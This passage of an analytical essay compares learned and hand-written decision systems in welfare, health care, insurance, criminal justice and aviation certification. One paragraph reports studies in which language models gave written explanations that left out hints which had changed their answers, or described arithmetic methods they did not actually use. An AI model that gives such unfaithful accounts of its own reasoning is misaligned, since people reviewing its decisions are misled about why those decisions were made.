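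The replacement was simpler and in one way harsher. The federal Medicaid agency had refused to let nurses set the hours again (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *DHS told to apply disabled-care tool*), so the state brought in another formula in 2019. The recipients' lawyer told The Markup that it removed about 30% of them from the programme altogether (*Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?*, 2020). *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the recipients' side, describes the new system as "less technically complex" than the old one and says many people lost their care before they could appeal. The state later paid $460,000 to settle a suit over improper cuts (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023).

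Data probably shaped Arkansas's first formula, although it looks hand-written. Its 23 groups match a home-care classification called RUG-III/HC. Guthrie and Poss (2013) explain in *Development of a case-mix funding system for adults* that developers derive such systems with statistical models and decision trees. They built one for people with both vision and hearing loss. Software suggested where to split clients into groups, the researchers could overrule it, and a panel that included government officials helped choose among the resulting trees. If the Arkansas groups were developed similarly, the sorting was partly learned from data, people set the hours by hand, and the two documented coding errors arose when a vendor turned the result into software. A vendor could also make an error with a trained model, such as installing the wrong version.

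### Stanford's vaccine list

In December 2020 Stanford Medicine used a formula to decide which of its staff would get the first COVID-19 vaccines. Only seven of the first 5,000 doses went to its roughly 1,300 resident doctors, who were treating COVID-19 patients every day, while some senior doctors and administrators working from home had high priority. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, stress that the formula involved no machine learning.

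People had chosen each part of Stanford's vaccine algorithm. Staff got points for age, for their job and department, and for meeting state health guidelines, according to Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line*. The points for jobs and departments depended on how common COVID-19 was in each. But residents rotate between departments, and in an e-mail described in Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020), they said they got zero points for location because they had no assigned one. They said they were also at a disadvantage on age because they were young.

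Suppose a simplified version of the formula adds a person's age divided by 100 to a location score between 0 and 1. A 64-year-old doctor who sees patients by video, but whose file still lists a ward scoring 0.5, gets 1.14. A 29-year-old resident in intensive care with no listed location gets 0.29. If the resident's location were filled in and intensive care scored 0.9, the resident would get 1.19 and go first. In this version, the missing location lowers the resident's score by 0.9, while the age difference accounts for only 0.35.

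Stanford could easily have discovered the problem. Andrew Beam, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told Ross and Brodwin that the hospital could have e-mailed staff to ask their job, age and level of training, then checked who ranked highest. He suspected that the developers skipped this test because they understood every factor and assumed the result would be fair. Karen Hao, who covered the story for MIT Technology Review, points out in Marketplace's *Algorithms for vaccine distribution have a weakness* (2021) that no residents helped design the formula. After residents protested, Stanford dropped the list the same day and vaccinated more than 2,000 health workers by the end of the weekend.

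The University of California, San Francisco medical centre also used a hand-written rule, and it worked much better. A team of doctors, administrators and ethics experts put everyone working in COVID-19 units and emergency rooms into one priority group, including cleaners. Just over half of the first 896 people vaccinated were nurses and residents.

### Cost in place of illness

Many American health systems use commercial risk scores to find patients who need extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used score, which The Markup identifies as a product of the company Optum. The model didn't use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and health systems used that as a measure of how ill the patient would be.

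Cost was a misleading proxy target in this case. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on white patients with similar illnesses. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

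More accurate cost predictions wouldn't have removed this bias. If two groups of patients have identical illnesses, but one costs $10,000 a year per patient and the other $7,000 because its members struggle to get appointments, a model that predicts cost perfectly will rank the second group as less in need. The model would also do well on the developer's accuracy tests, since they would compare predicted costs with actual costs. The bias fell by 84% when the researchers worked with the developer to predict a mixture of health and cost instead.

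### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal, so hospitals want early warning of it. In 2018 Epic, which makes the records software used in many American hospitals, released the first version of a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a logistic regression with fixed weights. Epic reported that the model ranked patients by risk with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

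*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined independent tests of this model and four others from Epic.

| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
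| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The sepsis tests covered more than 900,000 patients. In one study, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. In another, at the University of Michigan in 2021, about 66 of every 1,000 patients developed sepsis. The model flagged roughly 180 of every 1,000, but only 22 of those had sepsis, and it missed the other 44 who did. The deterioration model, by contrast, did almost exactly as well as Epic had reported, so a learned model doesn't always perform much worse when it moves to new hospitals.

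Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees and is harder to read than a regression, but each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 and beat the old one in all four. These results leave out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site, because Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available.

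False alarms remained common. When each site set its alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or get too many alerts. Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025. US regulators are about to drop the training-data disclosures that apply to models like these.

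### Both kinds of score on the same patients

One study in Patel and colleagues' review allows a direct comparison. Dana Edelson and colleagues (2024) tested how well six early-warning scores predicted that a patient would soon die or need intensive care, using 362,926 stays at seven Yale New Haven hospitals. One was the National Early Warning Score, or NEWS, a points table that a committee of British doctors agreed on. It gives up to three points for each of seven signs, such as pulse and breathing rate, and a nurse can add up the points by hand.

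eCART, a learned model, performed best, with an AUC of 0.895. NEWS, a points table, reached 0.829, slightly above Epic's learned deterioration model at 0.808. An older points table came last at 0.757. Edelson helped develop eCART, which is a reason for some caution about its lead but not about the comparison between NEWS and Epic's model.

Every score was tested on the same patients, a comparison that the welfare scandals couldn't provide. A hospital that knew only that a score was learned could not have told whether it was better than the points table. The gap in accuracy between the two learned models was larger than the gap between NEWS and either of them. Risk depends on more than accuracy, and a hospital would also want to know how nurses respond to each score.

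### Two insurers' tools

Two systems used in health insurance serve a similar purpose. One, Cigna's PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), checks whether the test or treatment on a claim is on the company's list of those it accepts for the diagnosis. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors could then reject mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files, and that they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool and that nobody goes without care because it reviews claims only after treatment. Patients may still have to pay for the treatment if Cigna rejects the claim.

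UnitedHealth's nH Predict is a learned model that uses records of earlier patients to estimate how long someone will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2023 that managers had pressed staff to keep patients' stays close to the prediction. Families of former patients sued that November, alleging that the company used the model to override doctors and cut off payment too early. UnitedHealth says the model only helps plan care and doesn't decide what the company covers.

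The families also allege that the model is wrong 90% of the time. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the families say only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. This doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, especially since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

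In early 2025, federal judges ruled on whether the complaints about the two tools, if true, described violations of the law. They did not decide whether the complaints were true, so the rulings do not establish that either tool wrongly denied care or payment. In February a judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrides them, but let the families pursue claims that the company broke its contracts and acted in bad faith. In March a judge in California dismissed some of the claims against Cigna and allowed others.

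A law limited to learned systems would cover nH Predict but not PxDx. nH Predict arguably warrants more concern because it affects care that frail people are still receiving, whereas PxDx mostly concerns bills for cheaper tests. But that difference comes from how each insurer uses its tool. Suppose a model correctly predicts that half of patients with a broken hip will need more than 17 days of rehabilitation. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, it cuts off half of them early. A hand-written limit of 17 days would cut off the same people. *The AIgorithm That Said No*, a commentary on UnitedHealth from the American Council on Science and Health, argues that calibrating a model to deny too much, knowing that few patients appeal, would be bad faith and not a statistical problem. An insurer could do the same by shortening a list of accepted treatments.

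In Marketplace's *When a senior is ill, can an algorithm decide length of care?*, STAT's Casey Ross explains that Medicare has since required a human in these decisions. A doctor signed each PxDx rejection, which suggests that this requirement may achieve little by itself.

### Proxy targets in written formulas

Proxy targets and distribution shift account for much of what went wrong with the learned models. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) discusses both as problems for systems built from data, but written formulas have closely related problems.

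A committee could easily write Optum's mistake of using cost to measure illness into a rule, by offering extra help to anyone whose care cost more than $7,000 last year. Anyone reading that rule could see that it relied on cost and question whether that was a good measure. In a learned model, cost is the target the model is trained to predict, so it influences every weight but need not appear among the inputs. A reviewer who checked only the inputs might find nothing wrong. Learning therefore makes this error harder to spot, although a duty to disclose the target would remove much of the difficulty.

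The Arkansas formula may contain the same proxy. Systems like RUG-III/HC group people by how much care they receive, sometimes including unpaid help from relatives, so someone who gets little care because no carer is available counts as needing little. A reader of the formula's 60 items wouldn't see this problem, because it comes from the data that researchers used to create the groups years earlier. The judges and lawyers in the Ledgerwood case concentrated instead on notice, coding errors and lost hours.

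Stanford's problem was a little different, because age is a good guide to the chance that an infected person will die. Suppose that COVID-19 is 100 times as deadly at 68 as at 29, and that a 29-year-old resident is 20 times as likely to catch it as a 68-year-old doctor working from home. The older doctor is still five times as likely to die of it, so a formula meant only to prevent deaths among staff might be right to put that doctor first. Stanford's critics thought that the hospital should instead have protected the people caring for infected patients. Obermeyer saw a parallel with his own study and told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that in both cases people had asked an algorithm "to answer the wrong question". Stanford's formula used the department on a person's file to estimate exposure, which failed for staff who had no department or no longer worked in person.

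### When the patients change

When an alert performs worse at a new hospital, part of the drop can come from the condition being less common there. Suppose an alert catches 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. About 31% of its alerts are correct at a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, but only about 11% are correct where 2% do. This happens with a points table as much as with a neural network, because only the share of patients with sepsis has changed.

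Another weakness of learned models is that they can pick up habits of the hospital that supplied the data. If doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they suspect sepsis, the order itself predicts sepsis there, but not at a hospital that gives everyone the test. A committee listing the signs of sepsis would probably not include a doctor's order for a test. Wong and colleagues suggest that something similar affected the first version of Epic's model, which counted antibiotics as a sign of risk. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model could score well in testing by flagging patients whose doctors didn't need the warning. Wong and colleagues also blame the labels Epic had used to evaluate the model, which weren't based on clinical criteria. The model's disappointing results were therefore due partly to a poor target, not just to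 new patients.

Fixed formulas lose accuracy with new patients too. RUG-III/HC explained 37% of the variation in care costs among long-term home-care clients in Ontario. When Bolster-Foucault and Holyoke (2023) applied it to people who had just left hospital, it explained only 23% of the variation in the time spent caring for them (*Resource Utilization Groups in transitional home care*). Data helped to shape RUG-III/HC, so this result is weak evidence about purely hand-written rules. Stanford's formula is better evidence. It relied on what jobs normally involve, and the pandemic had changed who met patients face to face. Beam described this as a gap between the theoretical population and the one on which Stanford ran the formula.

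Hand-written rules may transfer better to new hospitals when they rely on signs that mean the same thing everywhere. NEWS was developed in Britain and worked well in Connecticut, presumably because fast breathing is a bad sign in both places. A learned model limited to such signs might transfer equally well, and a hospital can refit it when its patients change, as Epic's second version allows.

Epic's shortfall was also unusually easy to see because the company had published an accuracy figure that other researchers could check. Arkansas never published an estimate of how often its formula gave people too few hours, and Stanford didn't test its list, so neither had a claimed accuracy to check.

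## Explaining, contesting and correcting decisions

A wrong decision does more harm if nobody can show that it is wrong or put it right. Supporters of special rules for learned systems often argue that decisions made by these systems are harder to challenge, which is plausible for large models. But some of the obstacles to challenging a decision are just as common with hand-written software.

### Secrecy, complexity and strange reasons

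Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that words like "opaque" and "black box" blur separate problems. One is secrecy, since people may not know that a company scores them, or how. Secrecy has little to do with technology, because a lender can hide a rule of thumb as easily as a neural network, and for the same reasons, either because the rule is worth money or because applicants might game it. Publishing code helps only those who can read it, and CILEX (2025), a professional body for lawyers in England and Wales, considers the vast majority of code illegible to untrained people.

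Machine learning makes more difference to complexity. Selbst and Barocas call a rule inscrutable if it has so many interacting parts that nobody can work through it even with full access. One test is whether a person could work out in their head what the rule would produce for a given case. This is easier if the rule has few variables, if each one always changes the result in the same direction and at a steady rate, and if the result never jumps. Anyone can do it with the three-factor housing sheet. Written rules often contain jumps, because officials like cutoffs. Bureaucracies also had very complicated rules long before computers, but a learned model can be far more complex than any of them.

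People can also read a rule and still not make sense of it. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive. They quote Paul Ohm's prediction that marketers will choose which shoes to advertise to us from the fruit we eat at breakfast. Such a rule could be very short, but nobody could tell whether it was a sound or fair basis for a decision. Insisting on causes instead of correlations might not help, since the causes of human behaviour can be just as surprising. Hand-written rules can be baffling too, but learned systems have this problem more often, because developers use machine learning partly to find patterns that people would never have guessed.

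Publishing a rule addresses secrecy and simplifying it addresses complexity, but neither justifies a nonintuitive rule. To justify such rules, Selbst and Barocas want developers to document how they built the model, including the options they rejected.

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, is more optimistic and argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, because people build them for a purpose and others can examine their inputs and outputs. This is a good reply to an agency that says its own system can't be understood, but it is less useful to a person who has one refusal letter and no access to the system.

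Any software can also leave people unable to object when its form has no place for the relevant fact. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an assessor in Arkansas's home-care programme who recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon was accounting software that the Post Office began installing in British branches in 1999. It used hand-written rules and no machine learning. If a branch held less cash than Horizon recorded, the subpostmaster who ran the branch usually had to make up the difference.

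Some of these shortfalls never existed. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Scotland recorded a delivery of £8,000, but the screen didn't close, so they pressed the button again. Because of a bug that was by then about five years old, Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office wanted this requirement removed, and in 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing it. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal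 proceedings* (2025) explains.

A defendant can rebut the presumption that a computer was working properly. EWI (2025), a professional body for expert witnesses, explains that once someone shows the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on the evidence must prove that it wasn't. But in the Horizon cases, the best evidence of a fault was in error logs held by the Post Office and Fujitsu, Horizon's developer. The subpostmaster had only a printout and a shortfall, and theft would have left the same evidence.

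In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute. But the legal presumption about computer evidence still stood in March 2026, when a member of the House of Lords complained of "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable", according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Stockwood, a minister, has said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*).

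The ministry's proposed reform would cover evidence generated by any software, including AI. That seems sensible, because a person accused on the basis of a learned fraud model would face the same presumption, with the added difficulty that there might be no faulty line of code to find.

### Idaho's secret budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme sets a yearly budget for each adult with a developmental disability who chooses to live outside an institution. In 2011 many people's budgets suddenly fell, some by 20% or 30%. When the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho asked why, the state replied that its formula was a trade secret, according to Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*. The ACLU sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and within weeks a judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

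The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes a simple calculation in which everyone started with the same amount, and software added or subtracted dollars for each answer on an assessment form. One woman started with $24,476.75, lost $3,190.68 because of her age and gained $8,881.87 because of her living situation, which brought her to $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

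Once they had the formula, the ACLU's experts investigated it, at a cost of about $50,000. The state had begun with 3,512 past records but used only 733 to fit the dollar amounts, mostly because the others had errors or missing data. Its officials estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of people too little. During the period when people could still ask a human to reconsider, 62% of the budgets reviewed were raised. When the ACLU's lawyer questioned officials under oath about how the formula produced its figures, each one named a colleague who supposedly knew.

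In March 2016 the court held that the formula was unreliable enough to violate the constitutional right to due process. It also found that seeing the formula wasn't enough for a fair appeal. Many of the inputs came from a 20-page assessment booklet whose publisher objected to copying. Participants could look at the booklet but couldn't use it at a hearing, so they had no way to prove that an assessor had scored them wrongly. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Officials could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which neither the legislature nor the agency had defined, and they gave no reasons when they refused.

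This was a learned system because statistical software had set the dollar amounts. But the booklet was a questionnaire that people had written, and the state withheld it for longer than it withheld the formula. The ACLU's lawsuit led to an injunction that restored about $30 million of assistance a year, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*.

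### A secret score in a sentencing hearing

Four months later, another court accepted a secret formula. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge ruled out probation because of how serious the crime was, Loomis's history and a COMPAS report that rated him high-risk. Loomis could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, which included 12 earlier arrests. But he couldn't find out how much each answer counted, because COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated the weights as a trade secret.

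In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. The court reasoned that Loomis could correct the answers and dispute the score, and the trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without it. But it ruled that a score must not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports to warn judges that the weights are secret, that nobody had validated COMPAS for Wisconsin, that some studies suggest it may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need regular updating. These warnings give a judge reason to be careful but don't show whether a particular score is too high or too low.

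The justices didn't know how COMPAS worked either. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that they had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers to explain it and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court refused.

Loomis's problem came from secrecy rather than learning, since he would have been no better off if a committee had chosen the weights and kept them secret. The courts may have ruled differently partly because Idaho's formula set a person's budget by itself, while a Wisconsin judge could ignore the score.

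### Rights that don't depend on technique

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to automated decisions whether or not the system learned its rule. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

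The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. A bank can't avoid the rule just by having an employee approve whatever the score suggests. The ruling would apply equally to a scoring formula that a committee had devised, provided a computer calculated the score.

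An Austrian phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025)). The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation that would enable her to understand and challenge the decision (the court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025)). The credit assessor must explain the procedure and principles it applied, and a complicated formula would not be enough. If it claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the two sides' interests in private (Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). A similar procedure in Wisconsin would at least have let the judges see COMPAS's weights.

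Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific main reasons if the applicant asks for them. It can't simply reply that the applicant's score was too low. The rule has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

Once the law requires an explanation, Renda and Engler's point about equal opacity is less relevant, and it matters how well each system's decisions can be explained.

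### What counts as a reason

Different people want different explanations. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that a developer may ask whether the system works as intended, while an applicant may ask what to do differently next time.

Even a lender that uses a points sheet can have more than one honest explanation for refusing someone. The official commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed or for all applicants, and the two comparisons can give different reasons.

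| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 5 | 42 | 12 |
| Debt compared with income | 8 | 22 | 14 | 18 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 14 | 13 | −1 | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 52 | 70 | 18 | 75 | 23 |

The main reason is debt by the first method and payment history by the second. Both answers are accurate. Because the sheet only adds up points, the applicant can check either one and see that 18 more points would have been enough.

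In a more complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose a model estimates a 30% risk of default for people who have recently both moved house and changed jobs, and 10% for people who have done only one or neither. A common explanation method, based on Shapley values from game theory, adds the factors in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the estimate. It attributes 10 percentage points to the move and 10 to the new job. These add up to the full 20-point increase, but they may mislead an applicant who has done both, because removing either factor would lower the risk by all 20 points. With thousands of inputs, any short list of reasons has to leave out most of these combinations.

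A language model can write a convincing explanation of its decision that isn't true. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some parts of the model estimated the rough size of the sum, while others worked out its last digit. But when asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Newer models have replaced all three, so these rates may be out of date, but an employer still can't assume that a model's stated reason for rejecting an applicant is the real one.

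People also give reasons that aren't the real ones. The textbook chapter quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that the law demands reasons because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias. Nobody expects a stated reason to be an accurate account of their thoughts, but it is still useful because others can check whether it is true and whether it justifies the decision. A model's explanation could be useful in the same way if a human reviewer checked it against the applicant's file and the policy.

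An investigator with access to the system can also test a reason directly by changing the fact it refers to and rerunning the case. Collier did this at St George's without reading any code. With a language model, the investigator would need to repeat the test many times because the answer can vary between runs.

### Editing a line and retraining a model

Suppose a benefits program wrongly counts a carer's allowance as earnings. A programmer can delete the allowance from the list of earnings, and this will affect only claims that include the allowance, unless another part of the program uses the same list. The agency can then run both versions on last year's claims and check every difference in the results.

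If a trained model makes the same mistake, its developer will usually add corrected examples and train it again. Retraining can alter every weight, so it may also change the results for people who have never received the allowance. Suppose the old model gets 900 of 1,000 test cases right and the new one gets 920. The new model could have corrected 50 of the old model's errors and made 30 new ones. The agency can find those 30 by running both models on the same cases, but it can't trace them to an edited line. After Amsterdam reweighted its training data to correct a bias, the bias appeared in the opposite direction, which suggests how hard it can be to correct one error without creating another.

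The difference is much smaller for simple models. The statistician could change a 2 on the housing sheet to a 1 with a pen. In an explainable boosting machine like Amsterdam's, a developer can adjust the effect of one factor without changing the others. Retraining can also fix problems that nobody could fix line by line. Epic's second sepsis model, for example, was clearly better than its first.

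A statistician with clean data could have refitted Idaho's budget formula quickly, but the state agreed in a settlement to replace both the formula and the assessment behind it. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), the state missed a June 2022 court deadline, partly because it chose to wait until conditions attached to federal pandemic funding had expired. The publisher of the new assessment also refused to let participants see its manual. The ACLU of Idaho reports that the publisher stopped working with the state after the court ruled against this secrecy in 2023.

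The court held the state in contempt in March 2025. In January 2026 the state was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). But the settlement let participants return to their earlier budgets if those were higher, so the delay hurt them less than it might have.

### How long the errors lasted

| System | Origin of the rule | Period | Approximate length |
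|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Written by people | 1999 until the High Court's findings in 2019 | 20 years |
| Robodebt | Written by people | 2015–2019 | 4 years |
| MiDAS | Written by people | 2013–2015 | 2 years |
| DUO | Unclear | 2012–2023 | 11 years |
| Idaho's budget formula | Fitted to data | 2011 until at least January 2026 | Over 14 years |
| Epic's first sepsis model | Fitted to data | 2018 until at least August 2025 at some hospitals | Over 7 years |
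| Rotterdam | Fitted to data | 2017–2021 | 4 years |
| Amsterdam Smart Check | Fitted to data | Pilot in 2023 | Less than a year |

These periods aren't strictly comparable, because some run until an organisation stopped using the system and Horizon's runs until a court recognised its faults. The table also leaves out undiscovered errors, which may be more common in systems that are hard to understand. Even so, it gives little evidence that errors in learned systems last longer. Both groups include short and long cases, and the two longest involved ordinary accounting software and a formula that only added and subtracted dollars.

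It seems to matter more whether someone with the power to stop the system was measuring its results. Amsterdam did this, and its pilot ended within a year. The Post Office treated apparent shortfalls as evidence against its subpostmasters, even though Fujitsu's engineers were finding and fixing bugs in Horizon throughout those years.

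## Checking behaviour against a specification: aircraft software and general-purpose models

Before an aircraft carries passengers, aviation regulators require something close to proof that its software works. Nobody had to provide such proof before the Post Office relied on Horizon. The regulators usually compare software line by line with a written specification, but this method doesn't work for neural networks. This limitation is the strongest evidence that learned and hand-written systems differ in kind as well as in degree.

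### Tracing requirements to code

Regulators in Europe and the United States accept DO-178C, a standard published by the industry body RTCA in 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. The worst thing that could happen if the software failed determines how many objectives the project must meet and how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Required coverage of the code |
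|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every branch |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | None | 0 | None |

For example, a simplified alarm might warn pilots if they are about to land with the wheels up. The developer turns this aim into a precise requirement: sound a horn if the wheels aren't locked down and either the aircraft is below 800 feet or the flaps are set for landing. More detailed requirements specify which sensors the program reads and how often. A programmer then writes the code. At every step, engineers record which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests check it, so a reviewer can trace requirements to code and code back to requirements. If a line of code serves no requirement, the developer has to remove it or justify it.

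The engineers write their tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. At level A, they must show that each condition can change the result while the others stay the same. The alarm has three conditions and so eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Wheels not locked | Below 800 feet | Flaps set for landing | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Sounds |
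| No | Yes | No | Silent |
| Yes | No | No | Silent |
| Yes | No | Yes | Sounds |

The first two rows differ only in the wheels, the first and third only in the height, and the last two only in the flaps. A rule with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but may need as few as 11 tests.

Flying the software and counting failures would take far too long, though it would be simpler. Regulators want fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. If the true failure rate is p per hour, the chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when n reaches about 3/p. For a rate of one in a billion, that means three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Certification therefore relies mostly on how carefully people specified, wrote and checked the software.

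### Where the method fails for a neural network

Suppose a developer trains a network to find the runway in pictures from a camera on the aircraft's nose. The developer can write the main requirement, such as locating the runway's edges to within two metres. But the detailed requirements that would normally come next can't be written, because nobody can state which patterns of pixels make a runway. The records that link each requirement to a piece of code therefore stop at the main requirement.

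The program that runs the network is short and only multiplies and adds numbers, so engineers can trace all of it to requirements. But what the network does with a picture depends on its weights, and because training sets those weights, no particular weight carries out a particular requirement. Test coverage also becomes much less informative, because a single picture of a sunny runway might run every line of the program and satisfy the coverage rule without showing how the network handles snow.

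This problem doesn't affect every neural network. ACAS Xu is designed to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. A table gave the right advice for each situation but took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues described a program that can prove or disprove statements about such networks. They proved, for example, that in a certain range of situations where another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, the networks they checked would never advise that the way was clear. They also found that some other desirable properties didn't hold.

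The ACAS Xu networks were learned, but people could specify exactly what they should do, and a computer could check some of that behaviour for every input in a given range. Few large hand-written programs are checked this way. Requirements tracing fails when nobody can specify the task in detail and the model is too large to analyse. Developers mostly use learning for such tasks, so the distinction between learned and hand-written systems is a fairly good guide to which systems are hard to check, but it misclassifies the ACAS Xu networks and the housing association's score sheet.

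### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute, called learning assurance, for cases where the developer can't trace a requirement to code. EASA asks instead for evidence about the data, the training and the finished model's performance. Its 2024 guidance covers models that stop learning before they enter service.

The developer of the runway finder would first define the conditions in which the network will operate. Suppose these include five kinds of light, four kinds of weather and three runway surfaces, which makes 60 combinations. The developer must then show that the data represent those conditions. A set of 12,000 pictures averages 200 per combination, but it may have none of a gravel runway in snow at dusk. An engineer can find that gap by counting the pictures for each combination, without understanding the network's weights.

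The developer also has to justify the choice of model, record how the training went, and test the trained network on pictures kept out of training. The network is checked again after engineers move it to the aircraft's computer, because the conversion can slightly change its calculations. The ordinary code around the network still goes through the usual tracing.

Statistics can give a limited guarantee about the network's performance. If engineers choose n test pictures at random from the conditions the aircraft will meet, then with confidence 1 − δ

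true error rate ≤ observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Suppose the network gets 1% of 10,000 test pictures wrong. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so the true error rate is probably no higher than 2.2%. Halving the margin would take 40,000 pictures. The guarantee no longer holds if the aircraft meets conditions that the test pictures didn't represent.

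An error rate of 2% per picture is far from one failure in a billion hours. The two figures measure different things, since a system can combine many pictures and discard an implausible one, but tests like this can't support the claims that regulators expect for the most critical software. EASA's 2024 guidance therefore covers systems that assist or work alongside people and leaves more independent systems to later guidance. A developer can also add a hand-written monitor that rejects the network's output when it conflicts with other instruments.

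EASA's learning assurance is an example of a duty that makes sense only for learned systems. Aviation law also covers hand-written software, but the developer must produce different evidence for it.

### A dangerous specification

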